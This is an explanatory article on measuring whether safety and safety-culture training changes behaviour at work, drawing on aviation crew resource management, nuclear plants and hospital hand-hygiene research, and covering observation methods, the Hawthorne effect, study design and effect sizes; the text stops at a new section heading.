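# Does safety-culture training change what people do? Behaviour at work and the fading of effects after training

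## What does it mean for safety training to change conduct?

Safety training teaches staff to do dangerous work without causing harm. Much of it covers fixed procedures, such as how to shut off a machine before repairing it. Safety-culture training has the wider aim of changing a whole workforce's values and habits around danger, such as whether people report near misses. Chemical plants, airlines, shipping companies and hospitals run both kinds of course and usually record who attended, but it is harder to establish whether the courses change what people do at work afterwards. The same question now applies to companies that develop advanced AI, which have published little about the results of their own staff training.

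In an invented example, a chemical plant sends its 200 maintenance workers on a one-day course. In the morning they learn isolation, which means cutting the power to a machine and padlocking the switch before anyone opens the machine. In the afternoon they learn about speaking up when a job looks unsafe. A year later the plant's managers might claim that everyone attended, that everyone passed the test, that people now work differently, or that fewer people get hurt. The managers could prove that everyone attended without having any evidence of how people work.

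### Kirkpatrick's four levels

The usual scale for sorting claims about what training achieves is one that Donald Kirkpatrick devised for his doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin in the 1950s and described in four articles in 1959 (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, *Kirkpatrick's Four Levels of Training Evaluation*, 2016). Its levels are reaction, learning, behaviour and results. *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (Kirkpatrick Partners, 2018) defines reaction as the degree to which participants find the training favourable, engaging and relevant to their jobs, and learning as the degree to which they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. Behaviour is the degree to which they apply what they learned when they are back on the job. Results are the degree to which the outcomes the organisation wanted occur because of the training and the "support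 and accountability package" around it.

At the chemical plant, a passed test is evidence of learning, padlocks on switches are evidence of behaviour, and the injury count measures results. Attendance is not on the scale, because a worker can sit through the whole day without forming an opinion of the course or learning anything.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, for reasons that differ from step to step. People can enjoy a course and learn little from it, or prefer a method that works badly for them. Baldwin, Ford and Blume, in *The State of Transfer of Training Research*, describe a study of a college baseball team whose coach gave every batter 45 practice pitches a day. One group received them in blocks of 15, one block for each type of pitch, while the other received the same pitches mixed, without knowing which type was next. The blocked group hit better in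 practice, but the mixed group hit better in games. Yet learners and trainers usually say they prefer blocked practice and believe they have learned from it. One baseball team is weak evidence for any claim about chemical plants, but the study does distinguish comfort, performance during training and performance afterwards, which course evaluations tend to treat as the same thing.

*A Meta-Analysis on the Relations Among Training Criteria*, which pooled earlier studies, also found that trainees' ratings of how useful a course was tracked later job performance more closely than did ratings of how much they liked it or measures of what they learned. This may be because trainees know whether their job will give them a chance to use the material, which a knowledge test does not measure.

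Whether people act on what they learn in training depends on many things outside the classroom. Donald Kirkpatrick named four conditions for a change in behaviour, which Peck lists in *The Kirkpatrick Model*: the desire to change, knowledge of what to do, the right climate (a supportive manager and no obstacles) and rewards for changing. A course supplies the knowledge and may encourage the desire, but the employer and the supervisor control the climate and the rewards. For example, someone who scored full marks on isolation may go back to a shift where the padlocks are locked away and production is three hours behind.

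Behaviour can also improve without affecting results when the course addresses the wrong problem. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick describe a sales manager who, worried about falling sales, orders a course in product knowledge from a training specialist. The specialist confirms that every sales representative knows the products by the end, but sales keep falling because ignorance of the products was never the cause. Similarly, if most injuries at the chemical plant come from falls, isolating machines perfectly will hardly reduce the number of injuries.

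Injury counts are also a weak measure because serious accidents are rare. Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes*, gathered 90 reports on workplace safety training and found only three studies that recorded accidents and injuries, too few to analyse. A plant that averages two serious injuries a year will have none in about one year in seven by chance alone. Managers who ran a course just before such a year would be tempted to credit the course. Hutchinson and colleagues also point out that a workplace can have no accidents on record and still be full of unsafe practices.

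### Culture, climate and two kinds of safe conduct

Safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation handles danger. A maintenance crew has a strong safety culture if its members take it for granted that production waits for a safety check, on the night shift as much as on the day of an inspection. Safety climate is narrower and easier to measure. It is what staff say, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts where they work, such as whether they agree that "my supervisor would rather finish late than skip a check". Their answers reflect the culture only as far as they perceive it and are willing to write it down.

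Hutchinson and colleagues divide conduct, which they call safety performance, into compliance and participation, a distinction they take from the psychologists Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin. Safety compliance is doing the safety tasks that the job requires, such as wearing protective equipment or padlocking the switch. Safety participation is voluntary action that improves safety, such as raising a concern or showing a new colleague how to do a risky job properly. In this scheme, knowledge, motivation and climate help to produce performance. A better climate score after a course is therefore encouraging, but it does not show that anyone's conduct has changed.

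The morning session on isolation aims for a fairly easy change in conduct, because the procedure has a right answer, one person can carry it out alone, and an observer can see whether the padlock is on. Speaking up has none of these advantages. Someone has to come across a reason to speak, recognise it, and judge that speaking is worth the trouble. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a month in which nobody raises a concern may mean that the plant was safe or that people were afraid.

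A culture also belongs to a group. A worker who leaves training determined to challenge unsafe jobs returns to colleagues with their own habits and a supervisor who may not have attended. If the supervisor responds to the first challenge with irritation, the rest of the crew learns that challenges are unwelcome, and probably remembers that longer than the course. Culture training is also harder to measure because it tells people which attitudes the company approves of, so some of the improvement in a later survey may come from staff having learned what to answer.

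### From the classroom to the job

When people use on the job what they learned in training, researchers call it "transfer". The most cited model, from Baldwin and Ford's *Transfer of Training* (1988), splits transfer into two parts. Generalisation means using the learned material on the job, where the equipment, people and pressures differ from those in the classroom. Maintenance means continuing to use it over time. A worker who practised isolation on a demonstration pump and then correctly isolates a conveyor belt has generalised the skill, and if he still does it nine months later, he has maintained it.

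One of the two parts can change without the other. Baldwin and colleagues cite research by Ellington and others on foreign-language training in the US Army. In that research, a longer interval after training went with lower scores on a standardised skill test, but not with lower supervisors' ratings of how well people generalised the skill. An evaluation that measures only one part may therefore miss a change in the other.

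The model's inputs are the trainee, the design of the course and the work environment. In *The transfer of training*, Grossman and Salas (2011) reviewed later research to find which factors under each heading matter most. For the trainee, they name cognitive ability, motivation, the belief that one can do the task, and the belief that the training is useful. For course design, they name realistic training settings, demonstrations of the right behaviour for trainees to copy, and exercises in which trainees make errors and learn to deal with them. Work environment factors include transfer climate, the signals at work that encourage people to use what they learned or discourage them from using it.

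Baldwin and Ford drew six links between these elements. Three run from the inputs (trainee characteristics, course design and the work environment) to learning and retention, and a fourth runs from learning and retention to transfer. The other two run directly to transfer from trainee characteristics and from the work environment. In their model, course design affects transfer only through what people learn and retain, whereas an indifferent supervisor can stop a worker from using a skill the worker has learned well.

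Trainers distinguish closed skills, which people perform in one prescribed way, from open skills, which leave them to decide when and how to apply a principle. Isolation, taught in the plant's morning session, is close to a closed skill, while speaking up, taught in the afternoon, is an open one. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Baldwin and colleagues report that most factors that predict transfer were more strongly related to it when the training taught open skills. Transfer from the afternoon session therefore probably depends more than transfer from the morning session on who the trainees are and the workplace they return to.

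The Kirkpatrick scale has gradually come to include the work environment, which Baldwin and Ford had in their diagram in 1988. The scale's revision in the 2010s put more weight on reinforcement at work. According to Kirkpatrick Partners' *The Kirkpatrick Model*, a "performance environment" that can support or block progress at every level was added in 2026.

### Losing a skill and dropping a habit

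Decay is the loss over time of a change that training produced. The term covers two processes that look alike in a record of behaviour but need different treatment.

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through lack of use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of military reservists, who may receive formal training only once or twice a year but must perform when called up. At the chemical plant, the emergency shutdown is the obvious candidate for decay, because workers practise its steps on the course and hope never to need them. Earlier research reviewed in the paper suggests that fixed sequences like this one (the paper's example is a pilot's preflight check) fade faster than continuous activities such as tracking a target. A procedure that is easy to teach and check can therefore still be among the first skills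 workers lose if they don't use it.

Erosion happens when people still know how to perform a behaviour but drop it because nothing at work supports it. The maintenance workers isolate machines every week, so they get regular practice. Suppose one of them padlocks the switch every time for the first month. Then he notices that his colleagues skip it on short jobs, that nothing bad happens to them, and that the supervisor likes the time saved. By autumn he uses the padlock only when the safety officer is about, though he could still demonstrate isolation without a mistake.

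That request is also a rough way to tell the two apart. A worker who cannot perform the procedure when asked needs practice. One who can but ordinarily does not already knows what the course teaches, so something at work needs to change, such as the supervisor's reaction, the time allowed for the job or where the padlocks are kept. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2022), in *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model*, maintain that organisations often send poor performers back to training when the more common cause is motivation or the surroundings. They give no figures for how common this mistake is, and they sell advice on the subject. Still, the mistake is easy to make, because ordering a retraining course is simpler than changing a supervisor's habits.

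Someone who stops performing a procedure will eventually lose the skill as well, so erosion left alone turns into skill decay. But a skill that seems to have decayed may never have been learned. When the US Navy asked the research organisation CNA for a way to measure the loss of skills between initial training and first use in the fleet, CNA noted that sailors might have forgotten some skills because they never learned them correctly. Without a proper test at the end of training, nobody can tell whether people lost a skill or never acquired it.

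### How to read an effect size

Studies of training rarely measure results the same way. One might count padlocks, for example, while another scores a questionnaire out of five. To compare them, researchers convert the findings into an effect size, written *d*. This is the difference in average score between two groups, or between two points in time, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

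Suppose that observers score the isolation work of two groups of workers out of 100. The trained group averages 65 and the untrained group 60, and in both groups the standard deviation is 10. Then

*d* = (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained worker does better than about 69 per cent of the untrained ones, though the two groups still overlap a good deal. With a standard deviation of 20, the same five-point difference would give a *d* of only 0.25. Researchers express the loss of a skill as a negative *d*, which means that scores fell. Some papers also correct *d* for unreliable measurements and write the corrected version as δ.

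How to interpret a measured change in conduct depends on what was compared. Where a study had a control group, Hutchinson and colleagues compared trained workers with untrained ones. For the 59 of their 100 samples that had no control group, they compared the same workers before and after training. A before-and-after difference includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. If a colleague lost a hand in the month of the course, people will work more carefully for a while, and that extra care will be counted as an effect of the training.

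An effect size also doesn't show how much the outcome matters. A *d* of 0.8 on a knowledge test may matter less to the plant than a *d* of 0.2 on whether workers isolate machines, so an average effect means little unless you know which outcome it refers to.

### Why organisations record attendance

Most organisations have far more evidence about the lower levels of Kirkpatrick's scale than about the upper ones, behaviour and results. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick cite 2009 figures from the American Society for Training and Development, which show that about 78 per cent of training events included some measure of reaction, 25 per cent a measure of behaviour and 15 per cent a measure of results. Peck reports later surveys by the same body, now called ATD. In 2025, 71 per cent of 222 organisations used Kirkpatrick's framework, but in 2016 only 35 per cent of 199 evaluated the business results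 of their programmes. The older figures count training events and the newer ones count organisations, so they do not show a rise from 15 to 35 per cent, but both suggest that the results of training usually go unmeasured.

The learning consultant Will Thalheimer put attendance at the bottom of the eight-level scale he devised as an alternative to Kirkpatrick's. Mississippi State University Extension describes this level as including signing up, starting the training and sitting through it. In an interview with Hoyle (2023), Thalheimer said that most people record only attendance, completion rates and learner surveys. This is a consultant's impression rather than a count, though it fits the survey figures.

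There are sensible reasons for preferring attendance records to observations of behaviour. A sign-in sheet or a course website produces the record with almost no effort. The record covers every employee, and filling it in requires no judgement. An inspector can check it against the staff list in a few minutes. Observing behaviour takes skilled people's time and covers only a sample of jobs on a sample of days, and two observers may disagree about what they saw. It can also turn up bad news, which a manager then has to explain.

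A trainer whose standing depends on a well-received course gains little by checking, six months later, whether anyone uses what it taught. Baldwin and colleagues complain that most studies of transfer don't report what the trainers were accountable for, whether satisfied trainees, test scores, use on the job or "just filling seats". They note that the management scholar Steven Kerr used training as an example in his 1975 essay on organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another.

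The attendance record shows who missed the training, which managers need to know before they send anyone to open a machine. To find out whether the padlocks are on the switches, someone has to check them on more than one shift, using an agreed definition of isolation.

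## How do high-hazard organisations measure behaviour after training?

High-hazard organisations can study behaviour after training by watching people at work, staging emergencies, or examining records of their work. Much of the published research comes from aviation, where regulators wanted to know whether crew resource management (CRM) training, which covers communication, teamwork and decision-making, was changing what pilots did in the cockpit.

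### Scoring teamwork with behavioural markers

Teamwork is harder to check than whether a padlock is in place, because observers first have to agree on what counts as good teamwork. Behavioural markers are defined, observable acts that a trained observer can score, such as a captain asking for the first officer's view before making a decision.

NOTECHS is a European system for rating airline pilots' non-technical skills, which four research institutes developed in 1997 and 1998. O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues (2002) describe it in *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills*. An instructor watches a pilot in flight or in a simulator and scores four categories on a five-point scale from very poor to very good: co-operation, leadership and management, situation awareness, and decision-making. Each category has three or four elements, with examples of good and bad conduct. The instructor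 then passes or fails the pilot, and a fail means the pilot's conduct endangered the flight or could have. The designers considered a category for stress and fatigue but dropped it because observers can rarely see either.

To test the system, the researchers gave 105 instructors from 14 airlines about three hours' training and showed them eight short films shot in a Boeing 757 simulator. They compared the instructors' scores with reference scores from two groups of experienced training captains. The instructors' pass-or-fail judgements matched the reference 83 per cent of the time for captains and 84 per cent for first officers.

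Those averages hide a difference between clear cases, on which nearly everyone agreed, and ambiguous ones. In one film, a captain persuades his first officer to accept a landing with an illegally strong tailwind. The reference score for the first officer was a pass, but 46 per cent of the instructors failed him, and the two expert groups had also disagreed. Scoring him meant deciding how firmly a junior pilot could object without making matters worse. This weakness in the measuring instrument matters because speaking up to a captain is one of the main things CRM courses teach.

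The instructors also tended to score behaviour that had not occurred. In three cases the reference entry for decision-making was "not observed", but only 14 to 22 per cent of instructors chose that answer. The others may have relied on their general impression of the pilot. O'Connor and his co-authors thought longer training would help, as would observing pilots for longer than a film of a few minutes allows. *Beyond reliability*, which tests a marker system for pharmacists, describes agreement between raters as generally poor in healthcare too.

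A marker score therefore depends partly on who gives it. If one instructor scores crews before a course and a stricter one scores them afterwards, the scores may not show a real improvement. Organisations can reduce this risk by having all raters score the same films and discuss their differences before assessing anyone, and by repeating the exercise from time to time.

### Ordinary flights and simulator checks

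In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit during a normal scheduled flight. *Methods used to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Flightcrew CRM Training* (O'Connor, Flin and colleagues, 2003) traces the method to a checklist that researchers at the University of Texas developed in the late 1980s. In the version it describes, the observer rates how the crew plan, carry out and revise their work in four phases of flight, from pre-departure to landing. The observer also records threats to the aircraft, the crew's errors and how the crew respond to them. Airlines normally keep names out of the records and promise not to punish anyone for what an observer sees.

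LOSA assesses crews across an airline or fleet, whereas NOTECHS rates individual pilots. An airline could use LOSA to find out whether its crews worked differently a year after a course, but it would need individual scores to decide which pilots should have more practice. The main risk with LOSA is that crews fly more carefully when observed, even if the observer has promised not to report them.

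In a simulator check, an airline can give every crew the same problem, such as an engine fire at the same point in the approach. This makes crews easier to compare than on ordinary flights, where one may meet a storm and another clear skies. A US military system called TARGETs also standardises the scoring. Its designers plan a series of events, list the acceptable responses to each in advance, and have an observer mark each response as present or absent. This leaves less to the observer's judgement than a five-point scale does, but a crew may lose marks for a good solution that isn't on the list.

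Crews know that a simulator check is a test, so it shows what they can do when they are trying to do well. That makes it better at detecting skill decay than erosion. A captain who has stopped briefing his first officer on routine flights can still give an excellent briefing in front of an examiner. In one comparison that O'Connor and his co-authors review, trained crews did better than untrained crews on all 14 behaviours in the simulator and on 12 of the 14 during ordinary flights. The difference is small, but it is a reason to check behaviour in both places.

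### Safe acts, drills and equipment logs

Factories and hospitals often measure behaviour by sampling safe acts. An observer visits the workplace with a short checklist and marks each relevant act as safe or unsafe. If an observer at the chemical plant sees 50 isolations and 40 have a padlock in place, the score is 80 per cent. Hospitals measure hand hygiene similarly. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists five moments when staff should clean their hands, such as before touching a patient, and the observer records how often they do.

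The score depends heavily on when and where the observer looks. Someone who visits on weekday mornings will learn little about the night shift, and someone with a quota of checklists may fill them in at a desk. Choosing times and places at random helps, but observers still see only a small share of the work. Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, note that direct observation often covers only 1 to 3 per cent of the occasions on which hospital staff should clean their hands. In *Hand hygiene compliance rates*, human auditors recorded an average of 255 such occasions a quarter, while an automatic system recorded 147,308.

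Sampling also misses actions that people almost never perform, such as an emergency shutdown. To test these, a plant can run an unannounced drill, in which managers simulate a fault or sound an alarm and observers time each step of the response. The drill tests whether people recognise the emergency and remember the procedure. However, it gives only one result for one crew, and other crews soon hear about it. Managers also have to stop a drill before it becomes dangerous, so the last and most difficult steps may go untested. Companies test office staff in a similar way with simulated phishing emails.

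Equipment can record behaviour continuously and without an observer. An aircraft's data recorder may log more than 100 measurements every second, as O'Connor, Flin and colleagues (2002) point out in *Methods used to evaluate the effectiveness of CRM training*. The airline can use these data to count heavy landings, but it can only infer whether poor communication caused them. Similarly, a log at the chemical plant might show that someone cut the power before a repair, but not whether anyone fitted a padlock.

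Electronic hand-rub dispensers have the same limitation, since they count lever presses but don't record who pressed or why. Hagel and his co-authors checked whether this mattered in an intensive care unit in Jena, Germany, by having an observer watch while the dispensers counted. Fewer than 5 per cent of the hand cleanings she saw fell outside the WHO's five moments. In that unit the electronic count was a reasonable substitute for observation, but a ward with many visitors might need its own check.

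### Why more incident reports can be good news

Most high-hazard organisations ask staff to report incidents and near misses. The number of reports depends on how often things go wrong, how often staff notice, and how often they report what they notice, so it is an unreliable measure of danger. Good safety training should reduce incidents while making staff more likely to notice and report them.

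Suppose the chemical plant has 100 near misses in a year and staff report 10 per cent of them, so managers receive 10 reports. After a course, near misses fall to 80 but staff report 30 per cent of them, so managers receive 24 reports. The plant has become safer, but the number of reports has more than doubled. A manager rewarded for low numbers might conclude that the course had failed, or let staff know that reports are unwelcome.

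A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. The 2003 review includes a study at Delta Airlines that treated fewer incident reports after CRM training as a sign of success. The training may have reduced incidents, but reports would also fall if pilots stopped reporting them. To tell which happened, an organisation needs a measure that does not depend on willingness to report, such as equipment logs. If the logs show the same number of power cuts and overpressures as before while reports of them rise, staff are reporting more. If the logged events rise as well, the plant has probably become more dangerous. What people report also matters, because an increase in minor near misses is more reassuring than an increase in serious injuries, which are harder to hide.

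### Asking people what they do

Questionnaires are cheap and can cover everyone, including those who work where observers seldom go, but they are a weak guide to behaviour. People who enjoyed a course may want to believe it worked, and respondents cannot report habits they do not notice. In one study in the 2003 review, 97 per cent of flight crew said six months after a nine-day CRM course that they had improved their behaviour in at least one way.

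Colleagues' accounts are somewhat better evidence than trainees' own. After pilots at one airline took a CRM course, flight attendants said that the pilots included them in briefings more often. An attendant knows whether she was at the briefing and has less reason than the pilot to exaggerate his improvement. One operator in the 2002 survey had managers, pilots and crew rate both themselves and one another, which let people see where their view of their own conduct differed from their colleagues' view. However, colleagues who know that someone has just taken a course may be looking for an improvement.

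### How nuclear plants evaluate training

Nuclear operators combine several of these methods in what the industry calls the systematic approach to training. US federal regulations define it as having five elements. The operator analyses the job, derives learning objectives from that analysis, designs and delivers training to meet them, and tests whether trainees have mastered them. Fifth, the operator evaluates and revises the training based on how trainees perform once they are back at work.

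Some months after a course, training staff typically ask workers and their supervisors which tasks the workers have performed and where they had trouble. Supervisors watch selected jobs, and a review group reads incident reports for errors that the training should have prevented. For instance, if technicians keep connecting a test instrument wrongly, the group can ask whether the course omitted the task or taught it badly, and so needs to change. If the course taught the task well but the technicians now work from an unclear procedure, the course doesn't need to change.

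This process helps find faults in a course and makes someone responsible for looking at behaviour. It is less useful for estimating how much the course achieved, because it usually doesn't compare trainees with people who did not take the course. The supervisors who provide much of the evidence may also be reluctant to report that their own crews are working badly.

### What airlines did, and what regulators require

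In 2001 few British aircraft operators had a formal way to find out whether CRM training changed behaviour. For a UK Civil Aviation Authority project, O'Connor, Flin and their co-authors sent a questionnaire to every operator in the country and received 113 replies (a 65 per cent response rate). The table shows how many evaluated their training at each of Kirkpatrick's levels, with learning divided into attitudes and knowledge.

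| Level | Any evaluation | Formal evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 61% | 16% |
| Attitudes | 21% | 4% |
| Knowledge | 36% | 9% |
| Behaviour | 53% | 23% |
| Results for the organisation | 33% | 33% |

Most of the difference between the columns comes from informal conversation, such as asking crews what they thought of the course. Fifty-nine per cent of operators carried out no formal evaluation at any level, and 88 per cent used no behavioural marker checklist. The figure for organisational results is probably too high. The researchers interviewed eight companies that claimed to evaluate at this level, and three were referring mainly to business and internal audits that had little to do with CRM.

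At two of the companies that did use markers, both with systems based on NOTECHS, the training captains had received no formal instruction in using them but felt able to rate accurately. Operators most often blamed the lack of evaluation on a shortage of time and resources, followed by a lack of suitable measuring systems.

The European rules of the period already required airlines to assess flight crews' CRM skills, using a method the authority accepted. The assessments were meant to give pilots feedback, identify who needed retraining and improve the training itself. The rules also required initial training to last at least two days for pilots who flew as part of a crew, and recurrent training to cover the whole syllabus again over three years (Dahlström, Laursen and Bergström, 2008, *Crew Resource Management, Threat and Error Management and Assessment of CRM skills*).

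Operators must still assess crew resource management (CRM) skills. In 2015, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance that operators should assess crews in the operational environment, debrief them, and use anonymous summaries to improve training. The UK kept the European operating rules in its own law when it left the EU. In the United States, airlines can train pilots under the Advanced Qualification Program, in which the test flight must include CRM, according to *What Happened to Crew Resource Management?* (Forrest, 2018). Forrest, a former manager of CRM training, also complains that some online courses count a pilot as present for as long as the computer stays connected.

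These rules require operators to assess every pilot. To learn whether its training works, an operator would also have to compare the scores of trained and untrained crews, or track crews' scores over time. In the 2002 survey, only 49 per cent of the operators that assessed behaviour used the results to evaluate their courses.

### Being watched changes behaviour

With any method that relies on a visible observer, people may also behave differently because someone is watching. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. Studies of hospital hand hygiene give unusually good evidence of its size, because electronic dispensers keep counting uses after the observer leaves.

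In the Jena unit, a medical student watched four-bed rooms during 48 two-hour sessions. The dispensers recorded 21 hand cleanings an hour while she was there and 8 an hour during the rest of the same shifts. According to WHO guidance, staff needed to clean their hands about 11 times per patient per hour. Hagel and his co-authors calculated that staff cleaned their hands on about 45 per cent of the occasions when they needed to while watched, and on fewer than 20 per cent while unwatched. The researchers could not control for workload, so busier hours may explain part of the gap. The staff also knew that the dispensers were monitoring them, which may have raised the unwatched figure.

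*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) accounted for busy hours by comparing the same hour on different days. Between 7 and 8 a.m. in a German intensive care unit, staff used the hand-antiseptic dispensers 2.56 times per patient when an observer was in the room, and 1.37 times in the same rooms on days without one. Use returned to its earlier level as soon as the observer left.

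Over the whole observation period, staff followed 70 per cent of the WHO's indications for hand hygiene. Rahe and his co-authors reduced this by roughly 24 per cent to estimate the true figure without an observer, about 53 per cent. But their dispenser counts were a third lower without an observer (2.6 uses per patient per hour, compared with 3.9), and a correction of that size would give about 47 per cent. Staff clearly followed the indications less often when no one was observing them, but the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

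Other hospitals found similar gaps. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, an electronic system in a São Paulo intensive care unit measured 70.6 per cent compliance with an observer present and 40.3 per cent without. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Hand Hygiene and the Hawthorne Effect* describes a study in which dispensers recorded 3.75 uses an hour when an auditor was present, 1.48 when none was visible, and 1.07 in the week before the auditors arrived. The last two figures suggest that people may have been slightly more careful even when the auditors were out of sight. Any such carry-over is probably brief, since Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that an auditor's effect lasted only a limited time.

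No single correction for the effect of being observed works everywhere. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compared open and secret observers in one hospital, matching their observations by occupation, department, time and place. Overall compliance was 78 per cent with open observers and 55 per cent with secret ones. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses but 11 for physicians, and 41 points in outpatient clinics but 11 in intensive care. A meta-analysis cited in *Burdens of infection control on healthcare workers* found effects ranging from −6.9 to 65.3 per cent. Who observes can also matter. Rahe and his co-authors say compliance in their unit was between 80 and 85 per cent when a well-known hygiene specialist observed it, compared with 70 per cent when the student in their study did.

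It is difficult to observe staff without their noticing. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs*, a hospital staff member describes nurses who saw the auditors arrive and warned colleagues to wash their hands. Staff took about a month to work out who the student observers were. Automatic monitoring avoids the need for observers, but *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* cautions that people may still change their behaviour if they know a system is recording them.

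An evaluation of training can still be valid if observation raises everyone's score by the same amount, because the difference between trained and untrained groups stays the same. This assumption is doubtful when the course has taught people what observers look for. Trained staff may then score higher than untrained staff while being watched, but behave no differently from them once the observer has gone.

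Staff in these hospitals evidently knew how and when to clean their hands, since they did it more often as soon as someone was watching. Their lapses when unwatched therefore look like erosion rather than skill decay. Rahe and colleagues conclude that more training is unlikely to help people who already have the knowledge but don't apply it.

### Ruling out other explanations

Even an accurate measure of behaviour does not show why the behaviour changed. Most early evaluations of CRM compared the same people before and after training. In the 2003 review, 83 per cent of the studies that measured attitudes used this design, as did every study of accidents or other organisational results.

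A before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of outside events, and it can also mislead if the organisation ordered the training after an unusually bad period. If a plant that averages two serious injuries a year has five, its managers may well send everyone on a course. The next year will probably be better whether or not the course works, because five was partly bad luck. The measurements themselves can also be biased. People who fill in the same questionnaire before and after a course may remember their earlier answers, and observers who know who has been trained may see what they expect to see.

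A control group deals with many of these problems. Suppose the share of isolations with a padlock rises from 70 to 82 per cent in trained crews, and from 70 to 76 per cent in crews still waiting for the course. The best estimate of the effect of training is 6 percentage points, because the waiting crews improved by 6 points without it. Choosing the crews at random prevents managers from sending the most willing ones first. Assigning whole crews is usually better than assigning individuals, because people who work together pass on what they learned.

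The effect can still spread from one group to the other. Rahe and his co-authors also counted dispenser use in rooms next to those with an observer, and found 1.55 uses per patient in the main hour, compared with 1.37 in the observed rooms on other days. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but we would expect it if the staff next door knew an observer was nearby. If a control group changes in this way, training looks less effective than it is.

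A staggered rollout trains everyone in a random order, so it can be used where managers object to withholding safety training. A plant with eight crews could train two each quarter while observers sample all eight throughout the year. In the first quarter, the six untrained crews serve as the comparison, and by the fourth there are none left. If safe acts increase in each pair of crews soon after its course, an outside event is an unlikely cause, because it would have had to reach the crews in the same random order. Because more crews are trained as the year goes on, the analysis has to separate the effect of the course from any general trend.

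Several rounds of observation before training show whether behaviour was already improving, and further rounds afterwards, for example at one, three, six and twelve months, show when any gain begins to fade. Observers need to define the behaviour the same way each time and keep track of who has left, because if the most careless workers resign during the year, the average will improve even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

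### How many observations are enough?

Even a well-designed study can miss a real effect if it collects too little data. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent power and accept a 5 per cent risk of finding an effect when there is none.

For accidents that occur independently, a standard approximation gives the number of site-years needed in each group, where a site-year is one site observed for one year:

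*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the yearly accident rates without and with training. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If training halves the rate from 2 accidents a year to 1, then

*n* = 7.84 × 3 / 1² ≈ 24.

The study would need 24 trained and 24 untrained plants for a year, or fewer plants for longer. If the rate starts at 0.02 a year, or one accident every 50 years, and falls to 0.01, then

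*n* = 7.84 × 0.03 / 0.01² ≈ 2,350.

Both cases involve the same halving, with about 47 accidents expected in the untrained group and half as many in the trained group, but at the lower rate these take a hundred times as long to accumulate. This is why the 2003 review describes accident rates as too low for a robust test of CRM in civil aviation, and why a company with a handful of sites cannot use the absence of disasters to show that its training works.

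Everyday behaviour provides evidence much faster. To detect a rise in safe acts from 70 to 80 per cent, the number of observations needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

Larger effects take fewer observations to detect, and a rise from 70 to 90 per cent would take about 60. Rahe and his co-authors calculated that they needed only nine one-hour observation periods, because staff clean their hands so often and an observer's presence changes their behaviour so much. They also tested only for an increase, which lowers the number required.

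The figure of 290 is correct only if the observations are independent, which is rarely true of people who work together. If one member of a crew skips the padlock, the others probably skip it too, so ten observations of one crew provide less information than one observation of each of ten crews. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of observations per crew and *r* measures how alike members of the same crew are. With ten observations per crew and an *r* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each group needs about 550 observations from 55 crews. With 100 observations per crew, the study would still need 32 crews in each group. A plant with eight crews could detect only a large change, even if it watched them all year, unless it pooled its results with other plants.

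## How much does safety training change behaviour on average?

A study at a single plant rarely includes enough crews to detect a modest change in behaviour. Researchers address this with meta-analysis, which averages the effect sizes from many studies and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, pooled 666 effects from 157 independent studies across industries. The average effect (δ) was 0.92 for trainees' reactions, 1.18 for learning, 0.61 for transfer to the job and 0.26 for safety indicators. Effects were smaller still for indicators of organisational safety (0.20) and of workers' health and well-being (0.15).

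If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained worker does better than about 88 per cent of untrained workers on what the course taught, 73 per cent on behaviour at work and 60 per cent on safety indicators. If training had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

Where people either perform an act or omit it, a standard conversion turns an effect size into a change in the odds:

new odds = old odds × e^(1.81 × *d*)

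Suppose workers at the chemical plant padlock the switch on 70 per cent of isolations, which is odds of 2.33 to 1. An effect of 0.61 would triple the odds, raising the share to about 88 per cent. A small effect on health could also be worth having. If 5 per cent of the workers get hurt each year, and the effect of 0.15 on health and well-being applied to injuries, the share hurt would fall to about 4 per cent.

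### Why the effect shrinks between the test and the injury count

An effect size measures the change a course produces relative to the total variation in the outcome, so it shrinks as other causes add to that variation. Test scores depend largely on what the trainer has just taught, but behaviour also depends on the workplace, and injuries depend on equipment, staffing and luck as well. In Canadian HR Reporter's *How effective is health and safety training?*, Lynda Robson, a scientist at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto, similarly says that company statistics can also change because of a new manager or work process.

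A very large effect on a test can shrink to a small one on safety even when the link at each step is moderately strong. If a course changed behaviour only through what people learned, the change in behaviour would equal the gain in learning multiplied by the correlation between the two. With a correlation of 0.5, a gain of 1.18 in learning would change behaviour by 0.59, close to the 0.61 that Bisbey and colleagues found. A correlation of a little over 0.4 between behaviour and safety indicators would then account for the 0.26 change in those indicators. These correlations are only illustrative, because the averages for different outcomes come partly from different studies and a course can also affect behaviour in other ways, such as through motivation.

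### Training that protects other people

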